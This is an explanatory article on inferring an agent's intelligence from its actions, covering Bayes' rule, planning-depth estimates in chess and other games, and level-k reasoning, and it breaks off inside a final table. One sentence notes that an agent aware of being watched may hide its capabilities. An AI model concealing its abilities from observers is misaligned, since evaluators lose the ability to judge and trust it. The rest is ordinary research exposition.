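# Inferring an agent's intelligence from its actions

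## What does it mean to infer intelligence from actions?

Inferring an agent's intelligence from its actions means estimating how capable it is from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, an organisation or a computer program. Chess players do this in the opening moves against a stranger, and employers do it when they read a work sample. Psychologists study how people form such judgments. Game theorists, who study situations where each party's result depends on the others' choices, ask what a rational player can learn from a rival's moves. Computer scientists write programs that model other agents.

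An observer, such as a rival, partner or examiner, wants to know an agent's capability, meaning what it can achieve when it tries, as distinct from what it does on one occasion. The observer cannot see capability directly and must infer it from a record of the agent's actions and their outcomes. Capability is somewhat broader than intelligence in the everyday sense because it also depends on knowledge, speed and good tools, and an outsider usually sees only the combined effect of all these.

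*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys how computer scientists approach this problem. It defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and predicts a property of the agent, such as its next action, its goal or the class of behaviour it belongs to. The property can also be the agent's capability. In work from the 1990s that the survey covers, Carmel and Markovitch modelled an opponent in games like checkers by how it values positions and how many moves ahead it searches.

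An observer infers another agent's intelligence to decide whether to trust it, fight it, bargain with it or guard against it. Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who knows what?* that judgments of competence influence whom people learn from, cooperate with, hire and choose as a leader. Such judgments also matter in conflict. Early chess programs planned as if their opponent were flawless, and according to Albrecht and Stone, researchers then recognised that a program could do better by exploiting a real opponent's limits. But trying to exploit a weakness may lose the game if the opponent turns out to be strong.

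### Five causes of one action

Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. She may have missed the threat, which would suggest low capability, or she may have seen much further than he has and be offering the queen for a forced win, which would suggest high capability. Her goal may not be to win, if she is playing a child. She may believe that her opponent is too short of time to notice. She may be making little effort because nothing is at stake. Or her hand may have slipped by chance. Capability, goal, belief (including belief about the opponent), effort and chance jointly produce the action, so an observer who wants to infer capability has to make some allowance for the other four.

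Researchers who formalise this usually write down how an agent chooses and then run the model backwards. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), an agent with goal g and belief b picks action a with probability

P(a | b, g) = exp(−β · Q(b, a)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(b, a′))

where Q(b, a) is the estimated cost of reaching the goal by the best plan that begins with a, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β is a positive number that sets how closely the agent sticks to the cheapest option. With two actions that cost 1 and 2, an agent with β = 1 picks the cheaper one 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. An observer who knows this rule can go from a sequence of actions to the goals and beliefs that make the sequence probable.

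The formula has no separate term for capability. Capability could affect Q, because a poor planner misjudges how good its options are, or β, because a poor player picks the best option less often. But a low β could equally mean that the agent is careless or bored.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) notes that much of the work on inferring goals has assumed that agents act optimally. An observer who makes this assumption fixes the agent's capability in advance, and so must attribute every odd move, apart from random slips, to an odd goal or belief. In the paper's model, agents make partial plans and replan as they go, so an observer can recognise an agent's goal even when the agent fails to reach it.

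Effort is easiest to see in a task from *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People's Competence and Effort* (Xiang, Vélez and Gershman, 2023). Cartoon contestants try to lift a box that requires 5 points of applied strength, so a contestant of strength 5 must use full effort and one of strength 10 only half. The reward is $10 in the first round and $20 in the second. After each round, participants rate every contestant's strength, and the effort of those who lifted the box, according to *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)* (Zimmerman, 2025). If a contestant fails for $10 but lifts the box for $20, and his strength has not changed, then he was strong enough in the first round and failed because he did not try hard enough. A second failure, at double the reward, would be much stronger evidence of weakness.

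Mercier and colleagues treat any single performance as an imperfect cue because chance can improve or worsen it. For example, a person might guess a right answer or be unusually tired on the day of the test.

Observation alone provably cannot distinguish the five causes in general, but varied evidence helps. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) shows that AI systems with similar overall performance can have very different capabilities and biases. Its method identifies these differences, which an average score would hide, by comparing results across tasks that make different demands. If a system fails only when an object disappears from view, and succeeds at equally hard tasks in which everything stays visible, it probably lacks object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist.

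### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic for working back from an action to a hidden property. Let the agent have one of two types, strong or weak, where a type is a hidden property about which others hold probabilities. The odds of "strong" are the probability of "strong" divided by the probability of "weak". After the observer sees an action,

odds after = odds before × P(action | strong) / P(action | weak)

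The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the action is if the agent is strong than if it is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the agent is strong, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is weak, and a ratio of 1 leaves the observer's belief unchanged.

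Suppose a player is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the odds of "strong" start at 1 to 1. A strong player makes a surprising move 10% of the time, and a weak player 30% of the time. If the observer sees one surprising move, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, so the odds become 1 to 3. The probability that the player is strong falls from 50% to 25%.

Both types make surprising moves less than half the time, but the strength of the evidence depends only on how their rates compare. Ordinary moves are evidence too. The strong player's rate of ordinary moves divided by the weak player's is 0.90 / 0.70, about 1.29, so one ordinary move would have raised the probability of "strong" from 50% to 56%. After one surprising move has lowered that probability to 25%, a second would lower it to 10%, if each type makes its surprising moves independently of one another. The result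 also depends on the observer's initial belief, so someone who was 90% sure of facing a strong player would still be 75% sure after one surprising move.

A shift of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose attacking a weak rival gains 2 and attacking a strong one loses 4. If the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, an attack loses 1 on average, so the observer should stay on guard. The observer should attack if the chance that the rival is strong drops to 25%, because an attack then gains 0.5 on average.

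How much we can infer from an outcome also depends on how hard the task was. Mercier and colleagues ask their readers to choose between an informant who answered an easy question correctly and one who failed a difficult question, and neither result is strong evidence about expertise. For example, if experts answer a hard question correctly 20% of the time and novices 2% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82, which lowers a 50% probability that someone is an expert to only 45%. A success has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises that probability from 50% to 91%.

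These inferences are only as good as the observer's list of types and the frequencies assigned to them. Albrecht and Stone warn that reasoning over a fixed set of types can lead to wrong predictions if the set is wrong, and that the observer cannot detect the error from the resulting probabilities. An observer who allows only for "strong" and "weak" players will tend to classify a strong player who is not trying as weak, and will grow more confident with every careless move. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* points out that simple methods of inference also assume the agent acts as it would if no one were watching. An agent that knows it is being watched may hide what it can do.

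### The games behind the evidence

Much of the evidence on capability comes from games, where the rules and payoffs are fixed, so the observer has less to guess about the agent's goals.

In a zero-sum game, such as rock, paper, scissors, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who always chooses rock will lose to anybody who notices, while a player who picks each option with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. Game theorists call a rule that assigns probabilities to actions a mixed strategy.

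A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* notes that when play is not in equilibrium, some player has either chosen a worse strategy than was available or misperceived the situation. The first looks like a lack of capability and the second is a false belief, but the observer cannot tell which it was from the move alone. The observer may also have misread the payoffs because the player wants something else.

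In the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If they play only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although both would have preferred 3. Mutual defection is the one-shot game's only Nash equilibrium.

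In the repeated game, the same two players meet again, and each can reward or punish what the other did before. If the continuation probability, the chance of another round, is 0.9 after every round, the game lasts ten rounds on average. With a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, steady cooperation earns 30 points on average. Steady defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 14, so a selfish player who looks ahead will cooperate.

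The reasoning changes if the players know how many rounds there will be. Both should defect in the last round, because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before then gains them nothing later, so they should defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Real players often ignore this argument. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game one hundred times, and the two did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of the report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), he pointed to people's inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves, which explains the cooperation by limited capability. But in the same few sentences he described the unforgiving strategy of the partner above and noted that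 it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, so he could also explain cooperation without assuming limited capability.

### Two claims, stated as likelihood ratios

One claim is that complex, confusing behaviour signals high capability, meaning that P(confusing behaviour | strong) / P(confusing behaviour | weak) is greater than 1. Behaviour is confusing to an observer who can neither predict nor explain it. A quiet pawn move by a grandmaster may baffle a beginner and look routine to another grandmaster, so the ratio depends on the observer. If the surprising moves in the worked example count as confusing, the claim is false there, because weak players make them three times as often. If the two percentages were swapped, the same move would raise the probability of "strong" from 50% to 75%. Bayes' rule doesn't supply these percentages, which have to come from evidence about how strong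 and weak agents behave.

The other claim is that shortsighted cooperation signals limited capability, meaning that P(shortsighted cooperation | weak) / P(shortsighted cooperation | strong) is greater than 1. Cooperation is shortsighted when the agent does not consider how its action affects later rounds. An extra difficulty here is that the observer can't see whether cooperation is shortsighted, because a player who cooperates out of habit makes the same move as one who has worked out that 30 is more than 14.

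People may explain cooperation by a person's goals, without considering ability at all. In an experiment from *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, participants read about a single choice on the game show "Split or Steal", in which two players each decide whether to share a pot of money or try to take all of it. When a player cooperated, participants inferred that he cared less about the money and was more averse to coming out ahead of the other player. However, the experimenters asked only about preferences and beliefs, so participants may also have thought the player naive.

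Either claim could be true but of little use. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 moves a 50% probability only to about 55% or 45%, depending on its direction. Even 45% would be too high for the observer weighing an attack, who would benefit from attacking only if the probability of "strong" fell below one third.

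## How can skill be estimated when the observer knows what good play is?

To apply Bayes' rule, an observer has to know how often strong and weak players would make a given move. In a board game, the observer can calculate those frequencies because a computer can show which moves look best to a player who searches a certain number of moves ahead, called the planning depth. The standard method is to compute the value of every available move at several planning depths, then find the depth and amount of random error that together best explain the player's moves.

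With values in place of costs, and with planning depth d added to represent one part of capability, the choice rule from the previous section gives move a the probability

P(a) = exp(b · Q_d(a)) / Σ exp(b · Q_d(a′))

Here Q_d(a) is the value of move a according to a search d moves deep, and b has the same role as the earlier β, except that it can also be zero, in which case the player chooses at random. To compute Q_d, a program plays out the possible moves and replies to depth d, scores the resulting positions by a rule of thumb such as counting pieces, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. Because the search for Q_3 stops after three moves, a trap that closes five moves from now doesn't affect it.

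Suppose a shallow search values move A at 1 and move B at 0, while a deep search values A at 0 and B at 1. If b = 2, a deep planner picks B with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. A shallow planner picks B 12% of the time and a random player 50% of the time. One choice of B favours "deep" over "shallow" by 7.4 to 1, but "deep" over "random" by only 1.8 to 1. After three such choices, these ratios grow to about 400 to 1 and 5.5 to 1. Luck is a less likely explanation when there are more moves to choose from. With eight further moves worth 0 at both depths, a random player picks B only 10% of the time, and one choice of B favours "deep" over "random" by 4.5 to 1.

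In practice the observer doesn't know b either, and has to estimate it together with d. If a player faces ten of the two-move positions and picks B in eight, the best fit is a deep planner with b = 1.4, under which the record is about seven times as probable as under random play. No shallow planner fits better than random play. Positions where every depth favours the same move give no evidence about d, but they help the observer estimate b.

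### Chess ratings from moves

Chess ratings normally come from results. The Elo system adjusts a player's rating after each game according to the result and the opponent's rating. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and grandmasters are usually above 2500. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, gives reasons to judge the moves instead: results depend on luck and the opponent's skill, and a professional may play only 50 games in a year. Those games contain well over a thousand moves.

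*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) uses the chess program Rybka 3 as its standard of good play, with the search depth fixed at 13 plies (a ply is one move by one player). It describes how a player falls short of the program with two numbers, rather than with an estimate of planning depth. Sensitivity s is smaller for players who can tell apart moves of nearly equal value, and consistency c is larger for players who more reliably avoid moves they can see are worse. A move that is worse than the best one by δ has probability p₀^(1/y), where y = exp(−(δ/s)^c) and p₀ is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

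They fitted this model to games played from 2006 to 2009 between players of nearly equal rating, in groups from 1600 to 2700. Each group had at least 5,000 moves. They skipped the first eight moves of every game, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Sensitivity improved from 0.168 in the 1600 group to 0.080 in the 2700 group, with one small reversal between 1800 and 1900. The 2700 players chose the program's top-ranked move 56.3% of the time and the 1600 players 42.9%.

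These fitted numbers imply that a single move carries little information about skill. Suppose a position has two legal moves, one of them a full pawn worse on the paper's adjusted scale. Under the model, a 2700 player chooses the worse move 7% of the time and a 1600 player 18%, so one such mistake favours the lower rating by 2.6 to 1. If the worse move is only a tenth of a pawn worse, the figures are 31% and 36%, and the mistake provides almost no evidence.

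Given thousands of moves, the method can test whether players as a whole have improved over time. Elo ratings cannot show this because they only compare players with one another. Regan and Haworth found nearly the same sensitivity for players rated 2600 in 1976–1979 (0.087) as in 2006–2009 (0.089), which is evidence against the common belief that ratings had inflated. But they fitted only the average for each group and left the margin of error for future work. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) applies the approach to individual ratings by including a chess program's evaluation of each move in the rating update.

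A simple count of mistakes would be a worse measure, because positions differ greatly in difficulty. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied 24.6 million moves from three-minute online games, in positions with at most six pieces. Tablebases list the outcome of these positions under perfect play, so a blunder is any move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock, so a player with few blunders may have had easy positions. Models like Regan and Haworth's partly account for difficulty because they compare each move with the alternatives in that position.

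### Estimates of planning depth

Researchers have struggled to model individual chess players' searches because the game is so complex. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game that is easier to model, four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, where players may place a piece on any empty square. The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and searches further along whichever line of play currently looks best. It also overlooks some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention. By fitting the model to a person's moves, the researchers could distinguish shallow planning from poor attention and from poor judgment of positions.

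Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They gained 90 Elo points on average. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 points and better attention for 46, while slightly worse judgment of positions subtracts about 7. These don't add up to 90, but the margin of error on the total is 26 points. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version. So planning depth is associated with skill in this game, but an observer who measured only depth would have missed most of the improvement.

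To check whether the estimate reflects how much people compute, the researchers gave another 30 participants 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time limit, as expected, but playing strength did not. According to the model, players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of greater depth.

The typical estimate of four to six moves is less certain than the finding that planning depth increases with expertise. Participants reported looking fewer moves ahead than this, and the estimate falls if the model stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. Depth still increased with expertise under a range of such stopping rules. An observer can therefore be more confident about which of two players plans deeper than about exactly how many moves ahead either one plans.

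*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) generalised the idea from depth to a budget, which is how long an agent runs its search before acting. In the paper's illustration, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. When the route is just as long but harder to work out, the agent goes to the blue star. A limited search budget can explain the change, but a model that bases choices on the true values plus noise can't, since those values are the same in both cases. Fitting budgets takes little compute for many kinds of search, because running a long search also produces the results of all the shorter ones.

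The first test used five simulated agents in a maze, with search budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, against 20% for the noise model. These conditions were ideal, because the agents followed exactly the search procedure that the method assumes. On human chess games, the method predicted 44.17% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.77% predicted by a rival model that varied how much players rely on habit rather than search. The inferred budgets still rose with the player's Elo rating. They also rose with the opponent's rating and the time allowed, so a budget measures how much thinking a player did, which depends on effort and circumstances as well as ability.

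With language models, the observer may have a written record of the search to compare with the moves. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 language models playing four-in-a-row against one another. For the 14 whose full reasoning was accessible, the study converted the text into trees of the moves considered. It then compared two models of how the players chose moves, one that used the whole tree and a shortsighted one that judged only the position right after the player's own move. The shortsighted model predicted the moves better for every language model fitted. On turns where only one of the two predicted the move correctly, it was the shortsighted model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. An observer who counted the moves ahead in the written reasoning would have overestimated how far ahead these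 language models effectively planned.

Planning depth did not predict a language model's win rate once Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth, the number of first moves the model considered. So the link between planning depth and skill in van Opheusden's human players may not hold for other kinds of agent. The tournament included GPT-5 and other models of its generation, and later models may plan differently.

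### Inferring a teammate's depth during play

The studies so far analysed games after they had ended, but a partner has to estimate a teammate's capability early enough to use the estimate. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that does this. Each player knows its own capability type, which here is its maximum search depth, but not its teammate's.

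The program begins with equal belief in every depth up to its own. Before its teammate moves, it searches the position one level deeper at a time, and records at each level how good every move looks. Its records from level 4, for example, show how the position would look to a teammate of depth 4. Once the teammate has moved, the program computes a loss for each depth, which is the value of the best move at that depth minus the value of the move the teammate made. It adds each loss to a running total B_d for that depth and converts the totals into probabilities:

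P(d) = exp(−B_d / T) / Σ exp(−B_d′ / T)

The sum runs over all depths d′ up to the program's own, and T sets how much noise the program allows for. When the program plans its next move, it draws a depth for its teammate from these probabilities and assumes the teammate will play whatever looks best at that depth. The researchers set T to 0.1 in their checkers experiments. A move with a loss of 0.2 at depth 2 and no loss at depth 6 then favours depth 6 over depth 2 by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, as in the worked example. They also capped the loss from any one move at 0.5 so that a single odd move could not determine the estimate.

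The benefit appears in a small game where two players take turns moving one figure. Coins worth 100 points lie behind a wall of fire, where each step loses 2 points. Two experts who search 20 moves ahead cross the fire and earn 1,490 points. A novice who searches 2 moves ahead sees only the fire and turns back. An expert who assumes that the novice plans as far ahead as he does keeps stepping into the fire while the novice keeps stepping out, and the pair ends with −20. The program infers the novice's limit after one step into the fire and stays out from then on, so the pair ends with −2. Knowing a partner's limits reduces the loss from failed cooperation, but the pair still can't reach the coins.

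Jin and colleagues then tested the method in a cooperative version of checkers, where an expert and a novice took turns moving for the same side against a single opponent. The search depths were 2, 4, 6 or 8. The scores below are wins minus losses as a percentage of games. Each figure in the middle columns is based on 600 games.

| What the expert does about the novice's depth | Opponent as deep as the novice | Opponent as deep as the expert | Overall |
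|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it from the start | 25.3 | −14.5 | 5.4 |
| Infers it during play | 26.0 | −21.2 | 2.4 |
| Treats all depths as equally likely throughout | 19.0 | −18.3 | 0.3 |
| Treats the novice as an opponent | 15.2 | −17.8 | −1.3 |
| Assumes the novice is as deep as the expert | 12.8 | −17.7 | −2.4 |

With 600 games, a score has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points. Against the weaker opponent, inference therefore clearly did better than assuming equal depth, scoring 26.0 compared with 12.8. Against the stronger opponent, it did slightly worse than making no adjustment, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the shortfall to wrong predictions early in the game, before the program's estimate had settled. A strong opponent can exploit those early errors, and the estimate may become accurate only after the game is lost.

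### A trusted standard, a known goal and full effort

All these estimates rely on a standard of good play, and few standards are perfect. Anderson and colleagues point out that a chess program may rank one move above another even when both lead to the same result, so a player who deviates from its first choice has not necessarily made an error. Tablebases avoid this problem but cover only positions with a few pieces.

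The observer must also know what the player is trying to achieve. A chess player with several moves that all draw under perfect play may choose the one that this opponent will find hardest to answer. If the program rates another move slightly higher, the player loses credit for a choice that improved his chances of winning. Jacob and colleagues had to infer goals and budgets together in their maze. Since they recovered the budgets almost perfectly, they suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from wrong estimates of what each exit was worth to the agent.

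The assumption of full effort fails even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people 90 phone puzzles in which they had to find a path through all the gems on a grid. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the first attempts of 65 participants with eight versions of a planning program that differed only in depth. In each group of puzzles, the version with the minimum depth required to solve them fit best. An observer who had watched only the easy puzzles would have concluded that these people plan one step ahead, even though they planned much further when they had to.

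A measured depth is therefore closer to a lower bound on ability than to an estimate of it, unless the tasks were hard enough to require the player's full ability. The same applies to machines. When Chen and colleagues ran the language model GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort, it searched more moves and won more games at high effort, even though its training was the same.

### When the player is stronger than the standard

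Suppose that in the worked example a still deeper search finds that A is the right move, and again values A at 1 and B at 0. A player who can search that far picks A 88% of the time. An observer whose analysis stops at the "deep" search will count each A as 7.4 to 1 evidence that the player is shallow rather than deep. If such positions are common, the observer grows more confident of the wrong answer with every move. If they are rare, the player mostly agrees with the deep search and looks like a deep planner with a low b, who plays well but sometimes makes mistakes.

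Regan and Haworth's study came close to this limit. They estimated the strength of Rybka 3 at depth 13 as about 2650 to 2700, based on the opinion of one of the program's designers. That was no higher than their top group of players, so some of the moves that the model counted as errors by those players may have been better than the program's choice.

Jin and colleagues proved a related result for players who never make mistakes. An observer of depth c can work out the correct probabilities for depths up to c, but only on the condition that the other player is no deeper than c. If the moves rule out every depth up to c, the observer learns that the other player is deeper, but not by how much. Once players can make mistakes, the observer loses even this signal, because no depth's probability ever drops to zero and the observer may mistake a brilliant move for a blunder. In their setting, a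 program with a stronger teammate plans as if the teammate had the same depth as the program.

Elo ratings do not have this weakness, since a player who keeps beating strong opponents gains points whether or not anybody understands the moves. Another way to avoid it is to compare a player with other players instead of with good play. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) trains one statistical model per skill group on that group's games, and assigns a new game to the group whose model gives its moves the highest probability. This requires no judgment about which moves are good, but it requires records from players at every level. A player stronger than anyone in the records would still end up in one of the existing groups.

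## How can depth of strategic reasoning be estimated from choices?

A chess program can grade a move from the position alone, but in many games the best choice depends on what the other players choose. In the guessing game, each player in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the group's average. The best guess is 40 if the average is 60, and 20 if the average is 30. An observer who sees a guess has no right answer to compare it with, and must ask what reasoning could have led to it.

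Level-k reasoning is a model of how people play such games. A level-0 player picks a number at random without thinking about the others, so a group of level-0 players averages 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which falls below 1 at level 10 and approaches 0, the guess everyone makes in the game's Nash equilibrium.

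The economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the first experiments with this game in the 1990s. Most first guesses are far from 0 and fit levels 0 to 3, as Georganas, Healy and Weber report in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015). Playing at a higher level is therefore not always better. In a group that averages 33, a guess of 22 wins and a guess of 0 loses. The best level is one above everybody else's, so to win, a player also has to estimate the others' level.

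### Updating over levels from repeated play

Real players rarely choose exactly what their level predicts. *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning* (Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues, 2012) uses the choice rule from the previous section to allow for error, but values each action by its payoff against level k − 1 opponents instead of by a search. The observer can then calculate the probability of each choice at each level and multiply these probabilities over many rounds.

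Guan, Maity and colleagues (2020), in *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games*, do this for a chase. A pursuer tries to catch an evader on an 18-by-18 grid before it reaches an exit, while random wind pushes both vehicles off course. Level-0 vehicles steer at random, and each higher level steers in the best way against the level below. For each possible level k of its opponent, a vehicle computes

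L(k) = P(s₁ | s₀, k) × P(s₂ | s₁, k) × … × P(s_N | s_(N−1), k)

where s_n is the position of both vehicles after n steps, and the vehicle's own level is known. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the k that makes this product largest.

Suppose that at three successive steps a level-1 evader would steer left and a level-2 evader would steer right. Because of wind, a vehicle reaches the intended square 70% of the time and is blown to the opposite side 10% of the time. If the evader goes right, right and left, the probability of those moves is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007 for level 1 and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049 for level 2, so they are seven times as probable under level 2. But if a level-3 evader would also steer right at all three steps, the probability for level 3 is 0.049 as well, and the estimator cannot distinguish level 2 from level 3.

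In the simulations, a level-3 evader could identify a level-2 pursuer with some confidence, but a level-2 pursuer had trouble telling whether the evader was level 3 or level 4, because both steer alike in much of the grid. Guan and colleagues note that, for the same reason, this mistake does the pursuer little harm. Against a level-2 evader, pursuers won 47.6% of 1,500 games at level 2, 51.7% at level 3, and about 51% at levels 4 to 6. The ambiguity is still a problem for an observer who wants to know how capable the evader is, not just how to catch it. The estimator also considers only levels below the observer's own maximum, so it cannot recognise a deeper opponent, a limit it shares with the checkers program in the previous section.

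Choices in cooperative games can also reveal depth of reasoning. In a stag hunt, each of two hunters can catch a rabbit alone, but they need each other to catch a stag, which is worth more. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) puts this game in a maze. A level-1 hunter assumes the other moves at random, and so goes for a rabbit unless the other happens to be near the stag. Higher-level hunters expect the other to pursue goals, which makes the stag worth pursuing from further away. In a simulation where the hunters' levels were fixed, the correct level became clear only after about 60 moves, because the opening moves led towards both animals.

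In their full model, the hunters also estimate each other's level as they play. Each hunter plays one level above its current estimate, which can't exceed a ceiling called the hunter's sophistication. Six people played 40 rounds each with computer hunters, some of level 1 and some of level 5. The researchers compared eight models in which a person's level stayed fixed with eight in which the person tracked the partner's level. The tracking models explained the people's moves better, and the best of them had a sophistication of 5.

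That figure is weak evidence of the limit of these people's ability. No computer hunter exceeded level 5, so nobody had a reason to play above level 6. High levels of reasoning also lead to nearly the same moves in this game, as they do in the chase. Yoshida and colleagues also show that a hunter who doesn't reason about the other hunter, but values the other's payoff, can behave exactly like a sophisticated one, so an observer could mistake kindness for deep strategic reasoning.

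When opponents are anonymous, an observer may instead estimate the mix of levels in the population. In a 2011 tournament, programs played three at a time as lemonade sellers choosing places on a circular beach. Wunder and colleagues entered a program that reasons in levels, and it won with an average score of 50.4, against 49.0 for the runner-up among eight programs. A player can thus use levels to choose a good reply without measuring what any one opponent is capable of.

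### A lower bound on ability

All these methods estimate the level at which a player acted. A player who guesses 22 in the guessing game may be able to reason only two steps, or she may be able to reason without limit but expect the others to guess around 33, which makes 22 her best guess. Georganas and colleagues distinguish a player's capacity for a game from the level she uses, which depends on whom she expects to face and cannot exceed her capacity. A guess of 22 therefore implies a capacity of at least two steps.

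How strongly a guess close to 22 suggests a limit on a player's reasoning depends on what capable players believe about their opponents. Suppose a player who can reason only two steps has a 60% chance of guessing close to 22, and an unlimited reasoner has the same chance if he expects level-1 opponents but otherwise never guesses close to 22. If all unlimited reasoners expect level-1 opponents, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the guess provides no evidence about the limit. If only 40% of them do, unlimited reasoners guess close to 22 just 24% of the time, so a two-step player is 2.5 times as likely to make that guess. The observer therefore needs to know what capable players expect of the rest of the group, which a single guess does not reveal.

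Even the lower bound depends on the assumption that everybody starts from 50. A person who expects an average of 33 because she remembers last week's game needs only one step to get to 22. Researchers can avoid this assumption by counting how many rounds of elimination a guess survives. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so higher guesses make no sense. If everyone sees this, guesses above 44.4 make no sense either, then guesses above 29.6, and so on. By this count a guess of 22 survives three rounds, although it counts as level 2 in the level-k model.

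People can adjust their depth of reasoning to their opponents. Georganas and colleagues had 116 students play each of ten games against three opponents: a random participant, the highest scorer on a set of quizzes, and the lowest scorer. In one family of games, players' estimated levels of reasoning were higher against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer. In the other family, the opponent made no clear difference.

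### Opponents whose play is known

Researchers can narrow the gap between level and ability by telling players what kind of opponent they face. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) paired 293 students in Taiwan with computer players. They told the students that each computer tries to earn as much as possible, believes that everyone else does too, and believes that everyone else knows this about the computers. A capable student therefore has no reason to stop reasoning early out of doubt about the opponent. In a comparison condition, the same students played against choices that other participants had already made.

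One task was a four-player ring game with three options per player. Player 4 had an option that was best whatever the others did. Player 3's payoff depended on her own choice and player 4's, so she had to work out what player 4 would do, and player 2 had to work out what player 3 would do. Player 1 needed four steps of reasoning. Each student played every position in two versions of the game, so their choices across positions showed where their reasoning stopped. The other task was a two-player guessing game in which the aim was to match one-third, one-half or two-thirds of the opponent's number.

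Students reasoned more deeply against the computers. The share who reached the top level, four steps, rose from 15% to 25% in the ring games and from 16% to 30% in the guessing games. Almost everyone found player 4's best option in both conditions, so the difference came from reasoning about others.

In the published counts from the guessing games, 55 students took two steps against human choices. Against the computers, 20 of these reached the top level, 4 rose to three steps, 13 stayed at two and 18 fell to one. So for more than a third of them, "two steps" was a severe underestimate of their ability. The 18 who fell suggest that the measure is also noisy, because a limit on ability cannot explain why somebody reasons less when the opponent is more predictable.

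Other experiments suggest that limits on reasoning ability are common. According to Chen and colleagues, the economist Ye Jin used a version of the ring game in which players moved in sequence, and found in 2021 that ability limited about half of those who reasoned two or three steps. In 2020, Bosch-Rosa and Meissner had each person play both sides of a two-person guessing game, which removes any doubt about the opponent, and 69% still did not choose the equilibrium.

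The computer design cannot distinguish four steps of reasoning from ten, so it still gives only a lower bound for people at the top level. It also depends on participants understanding and believing the instructions about the computers.

### Is a person's level stable from game to game?

If level reflects a general ability, a person who reasons deeply in one game should do so in others. Georganas and colleagues tested this with two families of games. In four undercutting games, players pick a number from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9, and mostly win by choosing exactly one less than the opponent. In six two-player guessing games, each player guesses a number within an allowed range and tries to match a given multiple of the opponent's guess.

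The table shows their results alongside those of Chen and colleagues. The last column gives the percentage of pairs of people in which the same person had the higher level in both games, counting only pairs whose levels differed in both. It would be 50% if levels were random.

| Games compared | Same level in both (%) | Same level by chance, as reported (%) | Same person ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
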